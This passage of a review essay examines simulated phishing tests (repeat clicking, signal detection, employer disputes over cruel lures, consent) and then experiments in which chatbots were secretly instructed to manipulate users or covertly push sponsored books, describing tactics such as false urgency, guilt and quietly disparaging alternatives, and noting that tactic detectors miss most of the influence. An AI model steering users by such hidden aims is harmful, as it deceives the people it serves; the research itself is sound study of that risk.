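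They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees rather than the effect of a recent failure. Their range of estimates doesn't settle this. At 1.4 points, lasting differences explain nearly nine tenths of the unadjusted estimate, but at 7.1 points, their preferred estimate, about 60% of it remains as an effect of the click. A temporary cause could also be inflating both numbers. If somebody clicks on two tests during an exhausting three months, the first click did not cause the second, and the person may be careful for the rest of the year.

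Every click also led to a training page, so the estimate combines the effects of the click and the page. The researchers suspect that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe. People who spent 20 seconds or more on the page had an 8.0-point higher chance of clicking next time, against 6.9 points for people who left within 10 seconds. But people chose how long to stay, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. At UC San Diego Health, people who finished an interactive exercise did better afterwards. That trial is better evidence about the page itself because it randomly assigned who saw one, and it found that the pages helped slightly.

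Clicking on one message raised the chance of clicking on the next by 11.1 percentage points when both used identical persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 4.1 points when they shared none. People may be vulnerable to particular tactics, in which case an organisation that keeps reusing one kind of lure will find more repeat clickers than one that varies its lures.

Hydari and colleagues also report that the right training page can almost eliminate the effect. With the plainest pages, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points. With pages that dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts behind a click and also urged people to report, the increase was 0.1 points. This is promising but hard to interpret, because each campaign paired one lure with one page. The pages about emotions and shortcuts appeared only after lures that played on curiosity, so the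 lure may explain part of the difference.

### Caution or skill?

An employee who reports every email as suspicious will never fail a phishing test, but will get little work done. Failure rates can't distinguish this person from someone who is good at recognising phishing. The difference matters more when money depends on the result, and Singh (2024) notes that employers may consider responses to simulated phishing when setting annual bonuses.

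Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a reader's sensitivity from their threshold for reporting. Suppose each email arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Fakes arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap, since some genuine messages look odd and some fakes look ordinary. The reader reports any email that arouses more suspicion than their threshold. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by fakes and by genuine messages.

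Both can be calculated from H, the percentage of fakes that people report, and F, the percentage of genuine messages they report by mistake. The simple version of the theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out for vision, assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of message. The function z turns a percentage into a position on that curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

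sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d' of 0 means people can't tell fakes from genuine messages at all. A positive c means they are reluctant to report, and a negative c means they report readily.

Suppose a group reports 80% of fakes and 20% of genuine messages. A year later it reports only 60% of fakes. What has gone wrong depends on the genuine messages:

| | Fakes reported | Genuine messages reported | d' | c |
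|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| A year later, if false alarms fall | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| A year later, if false alarms rise | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

If false alarms have fallen to 10%, people can still tell fake messages from genuine ones almost as well as before, but they need more convincing before they report anything. Encouraging them to report might be enough. If false alarms have risen to 40%, people can no longer tell the difference nearly as well, and encouragement would mainly produce more false reports. A simulation that sends only fakes and ignores reports of genuine mail gives the same result in both cases, and the same would be true if it tested users of AI assistants.

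Researchers who apply signal detection theory to phishing therefore mix in genuine messages. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* had participants rate 40 emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious" and calculated d' from the ratings.

People often do badly on such tests. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that participants detected phishing at close to chance in all of their experiments, although they were confident and considered the task easy. Part of the problem is that people mistake genuine emails for phishing. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each additional suspicious feature in a genuine email cut the odds of participants classifying it correctly by about 32%. If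 80% of people recognise a genuine message, one more suspicious feature would reduce that to about 73%. Teaching people a list of warning signs could make this worse, because genuine companies also send urgent messages with generic greetings.

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, 2016) found that people performed differently when judging emails than when deciding what to do with them. Someone who is unsure about a message can still decline to click, so a poor d' on a laboratory test need not mean a high failure rate at work. Researchers can check this by comparing people's test scores with records of what they do on their own computers, as *Challenges in Using Data Logs to Validate Phishing Detection Ability Metrics* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) set out to do.

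Making people more or less suspicious of emails in general may also do more good than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) concluded that interventions aimed at general suspicion had a greater net benefit than those aimed at detection ability. If so, training that only makes employees warier could still be useful, as long as it doesn't produce more false alarms than the security team can handle.

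### When attacks are rare

That point depends on how common phishing is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 emails are fake, and employees report 80% of fakes and 20% of genuine messages, as in the example. The security team would get 80 correct reports and 1,980 false ones. Real employees must report genuine mail much less often than this, since about 68% of the reports in Lain and colleagues' first trial were correct.

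The rarity of phishing may also change how people judge each message. In other search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and some researchers have reported the same for phishing. Sarno and Neider concluded that both a low share of phishing and a heavy email load can influence how people classify messages. Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* but did not find it. Participants saw phishing at a rate of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%, and the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, threshold or the share of fakes they missed. This is weak evidence against the effect, because participants who see phishing at a rate of 1% have very few chances to miss a fake.

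A better mail filter lets fewer attacks through, but if rarity does make people miss more, each one that arrives is more likely to succeed. Frequent simulations might then help by making fakes less rare. In laboratory experiments, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, 2023) found that more frequent phishing emails during training improved people's sensitivity and affected their response bias.

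## When is it acceptable to deceive employees in order to test them?

Running simulations more often also means deceiving employees more often, and they don't always forgive it. Four tests between 2020 and 2024 caused public disputes, and in each case people objected mainly to the lure.

### Four public disputes

In September 2020, Tribune Publishing, which owned nine newspapers including the *Chicago Tribune*, tested its staff with a simulated phishing email that falsely announced bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. The email credited the bonuses to "ongoing efforts to cut our costs", as Feder reported in *Robservations* (2020), at a time when the company was cutting pay, furloughing staff and closing newsrooms. In a letter to the chief executive published by NewsGuild (2020), nine union guilds called the email "utterly heartless", demanded a full apology from him and asked him not to require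 training for the people who had clicked. The company had already apologised for a "misleading and insensitive" topic. According to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*, it also defended its choice on the grounds that real attackers regularly promise bonuses and had fooled the company in similar ways before.

That December, the internet domain company GoDaddy sent its employees a phishing test, an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in a form with their personal details. About 500 people clicked, and two days later the head of security wrote to tell them they had failed, according to Fox Business' *GoDaddy tests employees with phishing email promising Christmas bonuses*. Some employees were upset, and many social media users called the test tone-deaf during a pandemic. GoDaddy apologised to those who had found the email insensitive and said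 it took security extremely seriously.

In April 2021, the British rail company West Midlands Trains tested its staff with an email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and falsely offered them a one-off payment. To claim it, they had to follow a link to what looked like a personal message from the managing director and enter their work login. The rail union TSSA published the email and the company's later explanation in *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains*. One worker at the company had died of Covid-19, and the union demanded an apology and a real bonus for everyone. In *Cynical and shocking* (Gahir, 2021), a union representative said the false promise of recognition had upset members even more than the false promise of money. The company replied that it had deliberately copied the language of real criminals, and it ruled out bonuses because the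 government was funding all train operators. The union said about 2,500 employees received the email, while Gahir reported more than 400.

The fourth lure was a threat. On a Sunday morning in August 2024, the information security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz sent staff, faculty and student employees an "Emergency Notification" falsely reporting a case of Ebola on campus, in an employee who had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. Alicia Riley, a sociologist there who studies deaths from infectious disease, told Lookout Santa Cruz that she had believed it at first. She called the test irresponsible and said that naming South Africa fed racism and misinformation about disease. The next day the university's chief information security officer apologised for causing "unnecessary panic" and acknowledged that the email could undermine trust in public health messages.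 In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, vice provost Hughey (2024) told staff that the team had based the simulation on a real incident and was reviewing its procedures.

Riley became suspicious, checked with colleagues and reported the email, as a security team would want, and the reply congratulated her on spotting a simulation. She was angry anyway, because a lure can do harm once someone reads and believes it, even if they don't click. People who don't click never see the usual training page, so UC Santa Cruz had to correct the false alert for everybody. Its health centre did so the same day in a notice, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), which told the campus that there were no cases.

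A false emergency also makes the next real one less believable. Rizzoni and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which employees stop engaging with genuine official messages because they fear being caught by another test.

### Would asking for consent spoil the test?

David Resnik and Peter Finn defend this kind of deception in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2017), though they are writing about research, not routine tests by employers. They argue that phishing does great harm and that experiments can help reduce that harm by showing what makes people fall for phishing, but only if participants behave as they would with real email. People who have just agreed to receive fake phishing emails will be looking out for them, so the results will make them seem more careful than they are. Asking for ordinary informed consent would therefore prevent the experiment from producing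 the knowledge that justifies it.

US rules on research with human participants let an ethics board waive consent. When Resnik and Finn were writing, the rules set four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
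4. Where appropriate, the researchers give participants the relevant information afterwards.

The current rules also limit the use of identifiable personal information to studies that could not practicably be done without it. This matters for phishing tests, which normally record each person's clicks by name.

Resnik and Finn believe that a careful phishing experiment can meet the four conditions. Researchers would have to minimise the risks, keep the data confidential and debrief participants by telling them afterwards what was false and why. Resnik and Finn also propose letting people opt out before the study begins, as a partial substitute for consent.

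Resnik and Finn's case depends on deception doing little lasting harm. In the evidence they cite, 28.7% of participants in studies involving deception reported some harm, compared with 17% in studies without it, but good debriefing removed the harm. On this evidence, an experiment without good debriefing would be hard to defend. Employers seldom debrief people in the way Resnik and Finn intend. An employee who believes a test message promising a bonus but is too busy to click its link may go on expecting the money.

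A more basic weakness of the opt-out proposal is that the notice has to conceal the study's purpose, because mentioning phishing would put people on their guard just as a consent form would. Employees who read the notice can opt out of unspecified research, but they can't make a decision about being deceived when they don't know it is planned. Staying in the study also doesn't prove that someone agreed to it, since people who never opened the notice stay in too. They may be the busiest employees or the ones who pay the least attention to email.

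Employees also depend on the organisation that is testing them. They may worry that refusing a security test looks careless or disloyal, whereas a student can usually refuse a stranger's experiment without consequences. The employer also decides what happens to people who fail. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, surveyed how organisations punish staff over security risks in general, including phishing. It found that 63% told the person's line manager, 42% had used disciplinary measures and 15% named and shamed people.

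These sanctions affect whether a test meets the minimal-risk condition. Staff at UC San Diego Health faced no penalty for clicking, so they risked little more than some embarrassment. The same email would be much riskier at a company that disciplines people for clicking. An ethics board would therefore need to know how the employer plans to use the results as well as what the email contains.

Most employers never have to go before such a board. As Rizzoni and colleagues explain, a workplace doesn't need consent for simulations that it treats as training or risk assessment. So a hospital could send its nurses a deceptive email as training, while a researcher would need a waiver to send them the same email as an experiment. The nurses' experience would be the same either way, so the legal distinction doesn't make the deception any more acceptable.

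Consent is also less likely to spoil the test than Resnik and Finn assume, because they treat it as an immediate warning. Someone who agrees on Monday to receive a fake email on Tuesday will be on guard, but someone who agreed in January to occasional tests during the coming year will probably have forgotten about them by September. More than half of UC San Diego Health's employees clicked at least once even though they knew that tests took place.

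An employer could ask employees to agree beforehand to be deceived, without telling them how, which is known as authorised deception. This might make everyone a little more careful and so lower the failure rate, but a randomised comparison could still be informative because every group would have had the same warning. A larger concern is that employees who refuse may differ from those who agree, in which case the results would apply only to those who agree.

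A general warning about suspicious emails is no substitute for employees' consent to be tested. Oregon Health & Science University gave its employees such a warning several days before it sent them a false offer of financial help with the pandemic. They knew that criminals might try to deceive them, but they hadn't agreed to let their employer do it. Some of them complained, and the university apologised, according to OPB's *OHSU apologizes after phishing test draws complaints* (2022).

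### What would employees accept?

In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues asked 793 people in the UK to imagine reviewing a plan for simulated phishing at their own company. Each person saw one of 16 versions of the plan, chosen at random, and rated it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). The versions differed in whether the employer had obtained employees' consent, whether the fake email promised more money, and what happened to people who clicked. The ratings give some idea of how much consent matters compared with the lure and the punishment.

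A plan with no consent, no promise of money and no consequences for clicking had an estimated rating of 6.47. Each feature changed that rating as follows:

| Feature of the plan | Change in rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Employees consented beforehand | +0.90 | below 0.001 |
| The email promised money | −0.47 | 0.023 |
| Clicking led to training | +0.29 | 0.324 |
| Clicking led to an interview with the employee | −1.64 | below 0.001 |
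| Clicking led to dismissal | −3.37 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Every feature except training made a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Consent made the plan more acceptable, but not by enough to offset a punishment. If the effects are additive, a plan with consent and an interview would score about 5.7, and one with consent and dismissal would score 4.0, both below the 6.5 for a plan with neither consent nor punishment. An employer that wants staff to accept the tests would gain more by giving up interviews and dismissals than by getting consent, although it could easily do both.

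The effect of promising money is less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, and in a separate analysis of the same data the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect looks surprisingly small given the anger at Tribune and GoDaddy. But the participants were reading about an imaginary company, and they weren't told that it was cutting pay or that a colleague had died. They also judged the plan knowing from the start that the money wasn't real, rather than believing in a bonus and then losing it, so the experiment probably understates how much a false bonus can hurt.

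Schwab and colleagues also found that ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, which the averages don't show. A company could therefore run a simulation that many employees consider perfectly reasonable and still outrage a large minority.

### Attackers don't avoid cruel lures

Tribune, West Midlands Trains and UC Santa Cruz all pointed out that real attackers use lures like theirs, which is a serious argument for using them in tests. An organisation that tests its staff only with inoffensive messages might never discover that they will hand over their passwords for a promised bonus. If the first false bonus offer they see comes from a criminal, it could harm them much more than an upsetting test would.

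But a test doesn't have to be cruel to show that people are vulnerable. UC San Diego Health's fake notice about vacation policy fooled almost a third of its recipients without offering money to people whose pay had been cut or frightening anybody about a deadly disease. An organisation worried about false bonus offers can show its staff a real example and explain it openly.

The comparison with attackers also ignores who is lying. When a criminal promises a bonus in the company's name, employees can blame the criminal. At West Midlands Trains, the company itself sent the thanks and the offer, then told staff it had used both to entice them. This gave employees a reason to doubt their employer's next message of thanks that a criminal's email couldn't have given them.

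Many employees don't object to phishing simulations, and some welcome them, including some of the 25 people Lain and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 study. Collard's *Breaking the stigma* reports a survey of employees in Europe, Africa and the United States in which 90.1% found the tests relevant and 90.7% agreed that they improved awareness of real attacks. Collard works for KnowBe4, a company that sells simulated phishing, so readers should treat the results with some caution. Even if the results are accurate, employees who consider the tests useful may still want to be asked first, or hate a particular lure.

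### Shame, distrust and hidden costs

Failing a test can be unpleasant even when the lure is harmless. *Going Spear Phishing*, the 2014 trial by Caputo and colleagues, sent employees fake phishing emails and debriefed them. A later review, *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), reports that most of the employees felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves for failing to spot the fake emails. It adds that some employees will be angry at their employer for deceiving them.

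Shame may make people more careful. *Plenty more phish* (University of Sussex, 2020) reports that researchers at the university's business school and elsewhere found shame and the fear of colleagues' disapproval to be better deterrents than technical protections, which can give people a false sense of security. An employer could take this as a reason to embarrass employees who click on phishing emails.

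In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler sent a deceptive email to 14 people in their normal work environment to study their reactions. Schwab and colleagues cite the study for its finding that some people responded to their mistake with shame and inaction. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the finding does show how a punitive programme could reduce clicks and still leave an organisation less safe. If someone who has entered a password on a fake site is too ashamed to ask for help, the attacker has more time to use it.

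CREST's laboratory experiment separated the effects of training from those of punishment. Some participants who fell for simulated phishing saw a brief training message, some had to take a mandatory course and some lost part of their payment. All three measures improved behaviour compared with a control group. But participants considered the course and the lost payment relatively unfair, and both seemed to make them more anxious. Brief training had neither drawback. Busy employees in real workplaces often close the training page, so the experiment's finding about fairness is more useful here than its finding about behaviour. The experiment gives employers little reason to punish people when a short explanation may work as well.

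Critics are more confident that mock phishing damages employees' trust than the evidence warrants. The German security researcher Melanie Volkamer argues in ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* that employees who catch their company tricking them once will wonder where else it is tricking them. Murdoch argues in *Still treating users as the enemy* that people report problems only if they feel on the same side as the security team, and that mock phishing damages this relationship. Both arguments are plausible, but CREST noted in its summary of earlier research that nobody had directly tested some of the claims about damaged trust. A good test would randomly assign departments to have simulations or not, then compare how much their staff trusted the employer and how often they reported real mistakes.

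Volkamer and colleagues also warn that employees might click on purpose in protest, or mistake a real attack for another simulation. Schwab and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to click if they recognised the email as their employer's test. The average answer was 2.1 out of 10, and neither consent, money nor punishment made a significant difference. Only 11 of the 793 participants gave protest as a reason for clicking. Deliberate clicking is probably uncommon, though people may be reluctant to admit to sabotage, and anger at a real employer could make it more tempting.

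Phishing tests also take many hours of staff time, and companies often underestimate their cost as a result, according to an analysis by Brunken and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. Someone has to choose the lures, adjust the mail filter, warn the help desk and answer the complaints. Google's security team writes in *On fire drills and phishing tests* (2024) that employees send in thousands of needless reports during a test, which the people who deal with real attacks then have to handle.

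### Announcing the test

In *Phishing attacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is sceptical of phishing simulations but doesn't tell organisations to stop running them. It warns that simulations erode trust between employees and security staff, and that punishing people for clicking on an email their own employer sent "starts to resemble entrapment". The NCSC therefore advises organisations to consult their HR department before running one. It also recommends counting how many people report a phishing email as well as how many click, because employees who fear for their jobs will hide their mistakes.

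The NCSC suggests having employees write their own phishing emails instead, perhaps as a friendly competition. To write a convincing one, they have to think about which colleague to imitate and what would make the recipient hurry. They can learn how attackers manipulate people without anyone deceiving them.

Google's security team would go further and replace surprise tests with announced drills. It compares the tests to early fire evacuation exercises. Organisers ran some of these without warning, as though the building were on fire, and by Google's account they were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances of survival. Deaths fell only after builders introduced wider doors, lighted exit signs and other protections, and modern fire drills are normally announced.

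Google still has to run annual phishing tests because of government rules such as those of FedRAMP, the US programme that sets security requirements for cloud services. FedRAMP's guidance requires companies to bypass their normal defences during a test. Google objects that this misrepresents the risk, and that attackers could get in if someone forgets to restore the defences afterwards.

In Google's proposed drill, employees receive an email clearly labelled as a phishing drill. It includes a description of what a real attacker might ask for, a link to further advice and instructions to report the email. The organisation records how many people complete the exercise, how soon the first report arrives, and how many reports it has after 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours. Nobody has to feel tricked, and everyone practises using the reporting button, including people who would never have clicked on a deceptive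 test email.

The drill could plausibly do much of what simulated phishing training does. If Lain and colleagues are right that the training works mainly by reminding people of the threat, an honest reminder might work nearly as well as a deceptive one. However, Google offers no trial of this, and failing a test may be more memorable than reading an announcement. An organisation could easily compare the two by randomly assigning some employees to announced drills and others to ordinary simulations, then sending everyone the same unannounced test a few months later.

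That final test would still have to deceive people. An announced drill can show whether employees know how to report a phishing email, but not whether they would notice one, because the email is labeled as phishing. The time to the first report likewise measures how quickly they follow an instruction rather than how quickly they become suspicious. Deception is therefore much easier to justify for measuring susceptibility than for teaching.

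A company can sometimes measure its failure rate by deceiving only a sample of its employees. If the true rate is around 10%, a test of 600 randomly chosen employees will usually get within about 2.4 percentage points of it. A company with 20,000 staff could leave the other 19,400 alone, debrief everyone it had tested and keep no record of who clicked. Measuring a small effect takes far more people. A trial that sent each person one email would need roughly 4,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as small as the 1.7 percentage points at UC San Diego Health.

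## How easily can an assistant mislead the person using it?

Researchers also have to deceive people to measure how easily an assistant can mislead its user. So far they have done this with paid volunteers rather than employees. In a typical experiment, a participant discusses a decision with a chatbot that has secret instructions to push one of the options. The participant learns about the instructions only at the end. A short conversation like this can change many people's choices, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers compare it with.

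### A bad adviser and a neutral one

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three hypothetical decisions each. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were one that looked like a scam, one over the buyer's budget, and one with a low price but a continuing subscription.

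Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. One randomly chosen group talked to a neutral version instructed to help the user. Another talked to a manipulative version with a secret target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the user came to prefer the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group talked to the same manipulative version plus a list of eleven psychological strategies, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

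With the manipulative version, participants moved to a harmful product in 61.4% of decisions, compared with 28.3% for the neutral version. For emotional problems the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for products, but the figures used here match its detailed results, where the possible outcomes add up to 100%.)

The neutral figure of 28.3% is surprisingly high for a model that was trying to help, partly because Sabour and colleagues also counted moves from one harmful option to another. Some people would therefore have been counted as moving to a harmful option whatever the model wrote, so only the difference of about 33 percentage points can be attributed to the manipulation.

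Even that difference combines two effects. The neutral version moved people to the good product in 31.7% of decisions and the manipulative version in only 5.3%, so people with the manipulative version received harmful advice and also missed out on useful advice. The experiment had no group without an assistant. Such a group would probably have ended up between the other two, so comparing the manipulative version with it would show a smaller effect.

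The decisions were also artificial, since the products had no brand names and nobody spent any money. Only 38 people discussed products with the basic manipulative version. The effect is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to real shopping.

Few participants seem to have suspected anything. Of those who discussed products with the basic manipulative version, 86.8% described it as helpful and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

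### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with a comparison group that used no AI. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on three topics, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

In the public policy experiments, participants rated their opinion of a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two made-up funds, one steady and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two made-up supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects.

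The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. The second group talked for at least five turns to a "goal only" version of Gemini, which the researchers had secretly given a side to promote and instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group talked to a "told to manipulate" version, which the researchers had also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

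Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Those who started out opposed to the promoted side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started out neutral or in favour counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

The researchers also measured what people were willing to do. They asked participants to sign a petition, or to consult a financial or health adviser about their choice. Participants could then donate bonus money to a campaign group, invest it in the plan they had just made, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. They believed this money was at stake, but the campaign groups were fictitious and no investment took place.

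Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance experiments, 327 people who talked to the version told to manipulate flipped and 175 did not. In the control group, 153 flipped and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore:

(327 / 175) ÷ (153 / 282) = 3.44

A ratio of 1 means the assistant and the cards had the same effect, and a higher ratio means the assistant had a larger effect. In this example, 65% of people flipped after talking to the assistant and 35% after reading the cards, so people were less than twice as likely to flip with the assistant, not 3.44 times as likely.

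In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the goal-only version and the second is for the version told to manipulate. A dagger marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04† |
| Flipped belief | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79† / 1.42 |
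| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16† / 1.20† | 1.05† / 1.07† |
| Donated, invested or spent bonus money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02† / 1.16† |

The assistant changed opinions more than it changed behaviour. In public policy, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 12.1% after reading the cards, but this difference could be due to chance. The clearest effect on behaviour was in finance, where 62% invested their bonus in their plan, compared with 52% of the control group.

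Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, though they strengthened their beliefs less often. An assistant tested only on Americans could therefore have quite different effects elsewhere.

### The odd results on health

On health, people who talked to the goal-only version were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read a set of cards (odds ratio 0.73). In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, King (2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health topics.

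The raw counts look different from the odds ratios. Among people who started out neutral or in favour, the version of the assistant told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59% on health, 56% on policy and 49% on finance. The cards did so for 58% on health, 47% on policy and only 17% on finance. Much of the assistant's apparent strength in finance and weakness in health therefore comes from differences in how well the cards did. The health cards contained what looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may be more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

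The assistant may also have been worse on health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made its conversation less flexible.

The cards favoured one side in all nine experiments, so the odds ratios show how much more a conversation changes people's minds than one-sided reading does, not how it compares with balanced information. A neutral control group would probably have made the assistant's influence look larger. But talking may have helped people understand the funds better than the cards could, so some of the changes in finance may have come from learning.

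Changing someone's mind also doesn't necessarily harm them. Gemini promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and neither choice was a mistake. The goal-only version had instructions not to deceive, so some of its influence may have come from ordinary arguments. It hid which side it was on, which is objectionable, but someone who changes their mind because of a good argument has not necessarily been misled. Sabour and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by deciding beforehand which option was best, although that is easier for an imaginary fitness tracker than for a government policy.

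### More tactics, little more influence

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check Gemini's replies for eight types of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They checked only the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when they told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal.

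More than tripling the share of replies with cues had little effect on participants. In public policy, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. The version told to manipulate did have more effect on some beliefs about finance and health, so manipulative tactics may sometimes help. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so the reason is hard to establish.

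Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other people or cast doubt on outside sources of information. This doesn't prove that fear and guilt backfire, because Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting its arguments. The counts of these cues are also rough, since the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

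Sabour and colleagues' experiment supports this. With the eleven strategies added, the manipulative version moved people to a harmful option 59.6% of the time for products and 41.5% for emotional problems, almost the same as without them. Nearly all of the effect came from telling the model what to aim for.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether manipulative language predicts influence in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness, investing or privacy, and gave some versions of it a hidden aim. Some of these aims were harmful, such as making the user dependent on the assistant or selling them something. A harmful aim about doubled the odds that a person would move towards the belief it favoured.

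The researchers then scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, but its correlation was only 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers also had language models read each conversation and predict the person's new opinion, and the predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The conversations therefore contained clues about who would change their mind, but looking for manipulative tactics did not pick up most of them.

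This is a good reason to test people as well as the assistant's messages. A company could remove every guilt trip and false deadline from its assistant's replies, and the assistant could still politely steer people wherever the company wants.

The study by Shen and colleagues also shows how hard it is to define harm. One belief they used to measure a hidden aim was that AI tools can be beneficial for learning. Someone could reasonably come to believe this after a good conversation, whether or not the assistant had that aim.

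### An assistant that secretly sells

Most assistants have no reason to push people towards bad ways of coping with a quarrel, but selling things is a much more common motive. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year.

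Ordinary advertising in an AI product differs from an assistant that secretly favours sponsors. According to a review of companies' public documents in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft keeps paid advertisements separate from Copilot's answers, and Google places them above, below or within its AI summaries. The experiments on covert selling test what could happen if a company told the assistant itself to sell.

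In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others talked to an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly labelled a fifth of the books it showed each person as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing without influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

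| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

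Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and each participant's score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average over all participants.

This is the most useful of these experiments for judging the influence of an ordinary commercial motive, because it separates the effect of the assistant's persuasion from the effect of using an assistant at all. Replacing the search engine with a neutral assistant did not significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book, but telling the assistant to persuade more than doubled that number.

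The assistant was less effective when asked to hide its persuasion, though it still influenced many people. In the openly persuasive version, it praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding reservations about the other books and describing them flatly. When it hid its persuasion, it described the other books more fairly, which seems to be why it was less effective. The assistant rarely made things up, so someone who checked every sentence might have found nothing false and still have chosen a sponsored book.

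The labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single trial, because the researchers recruited the people who saw the labels a few weeks after those who did not.

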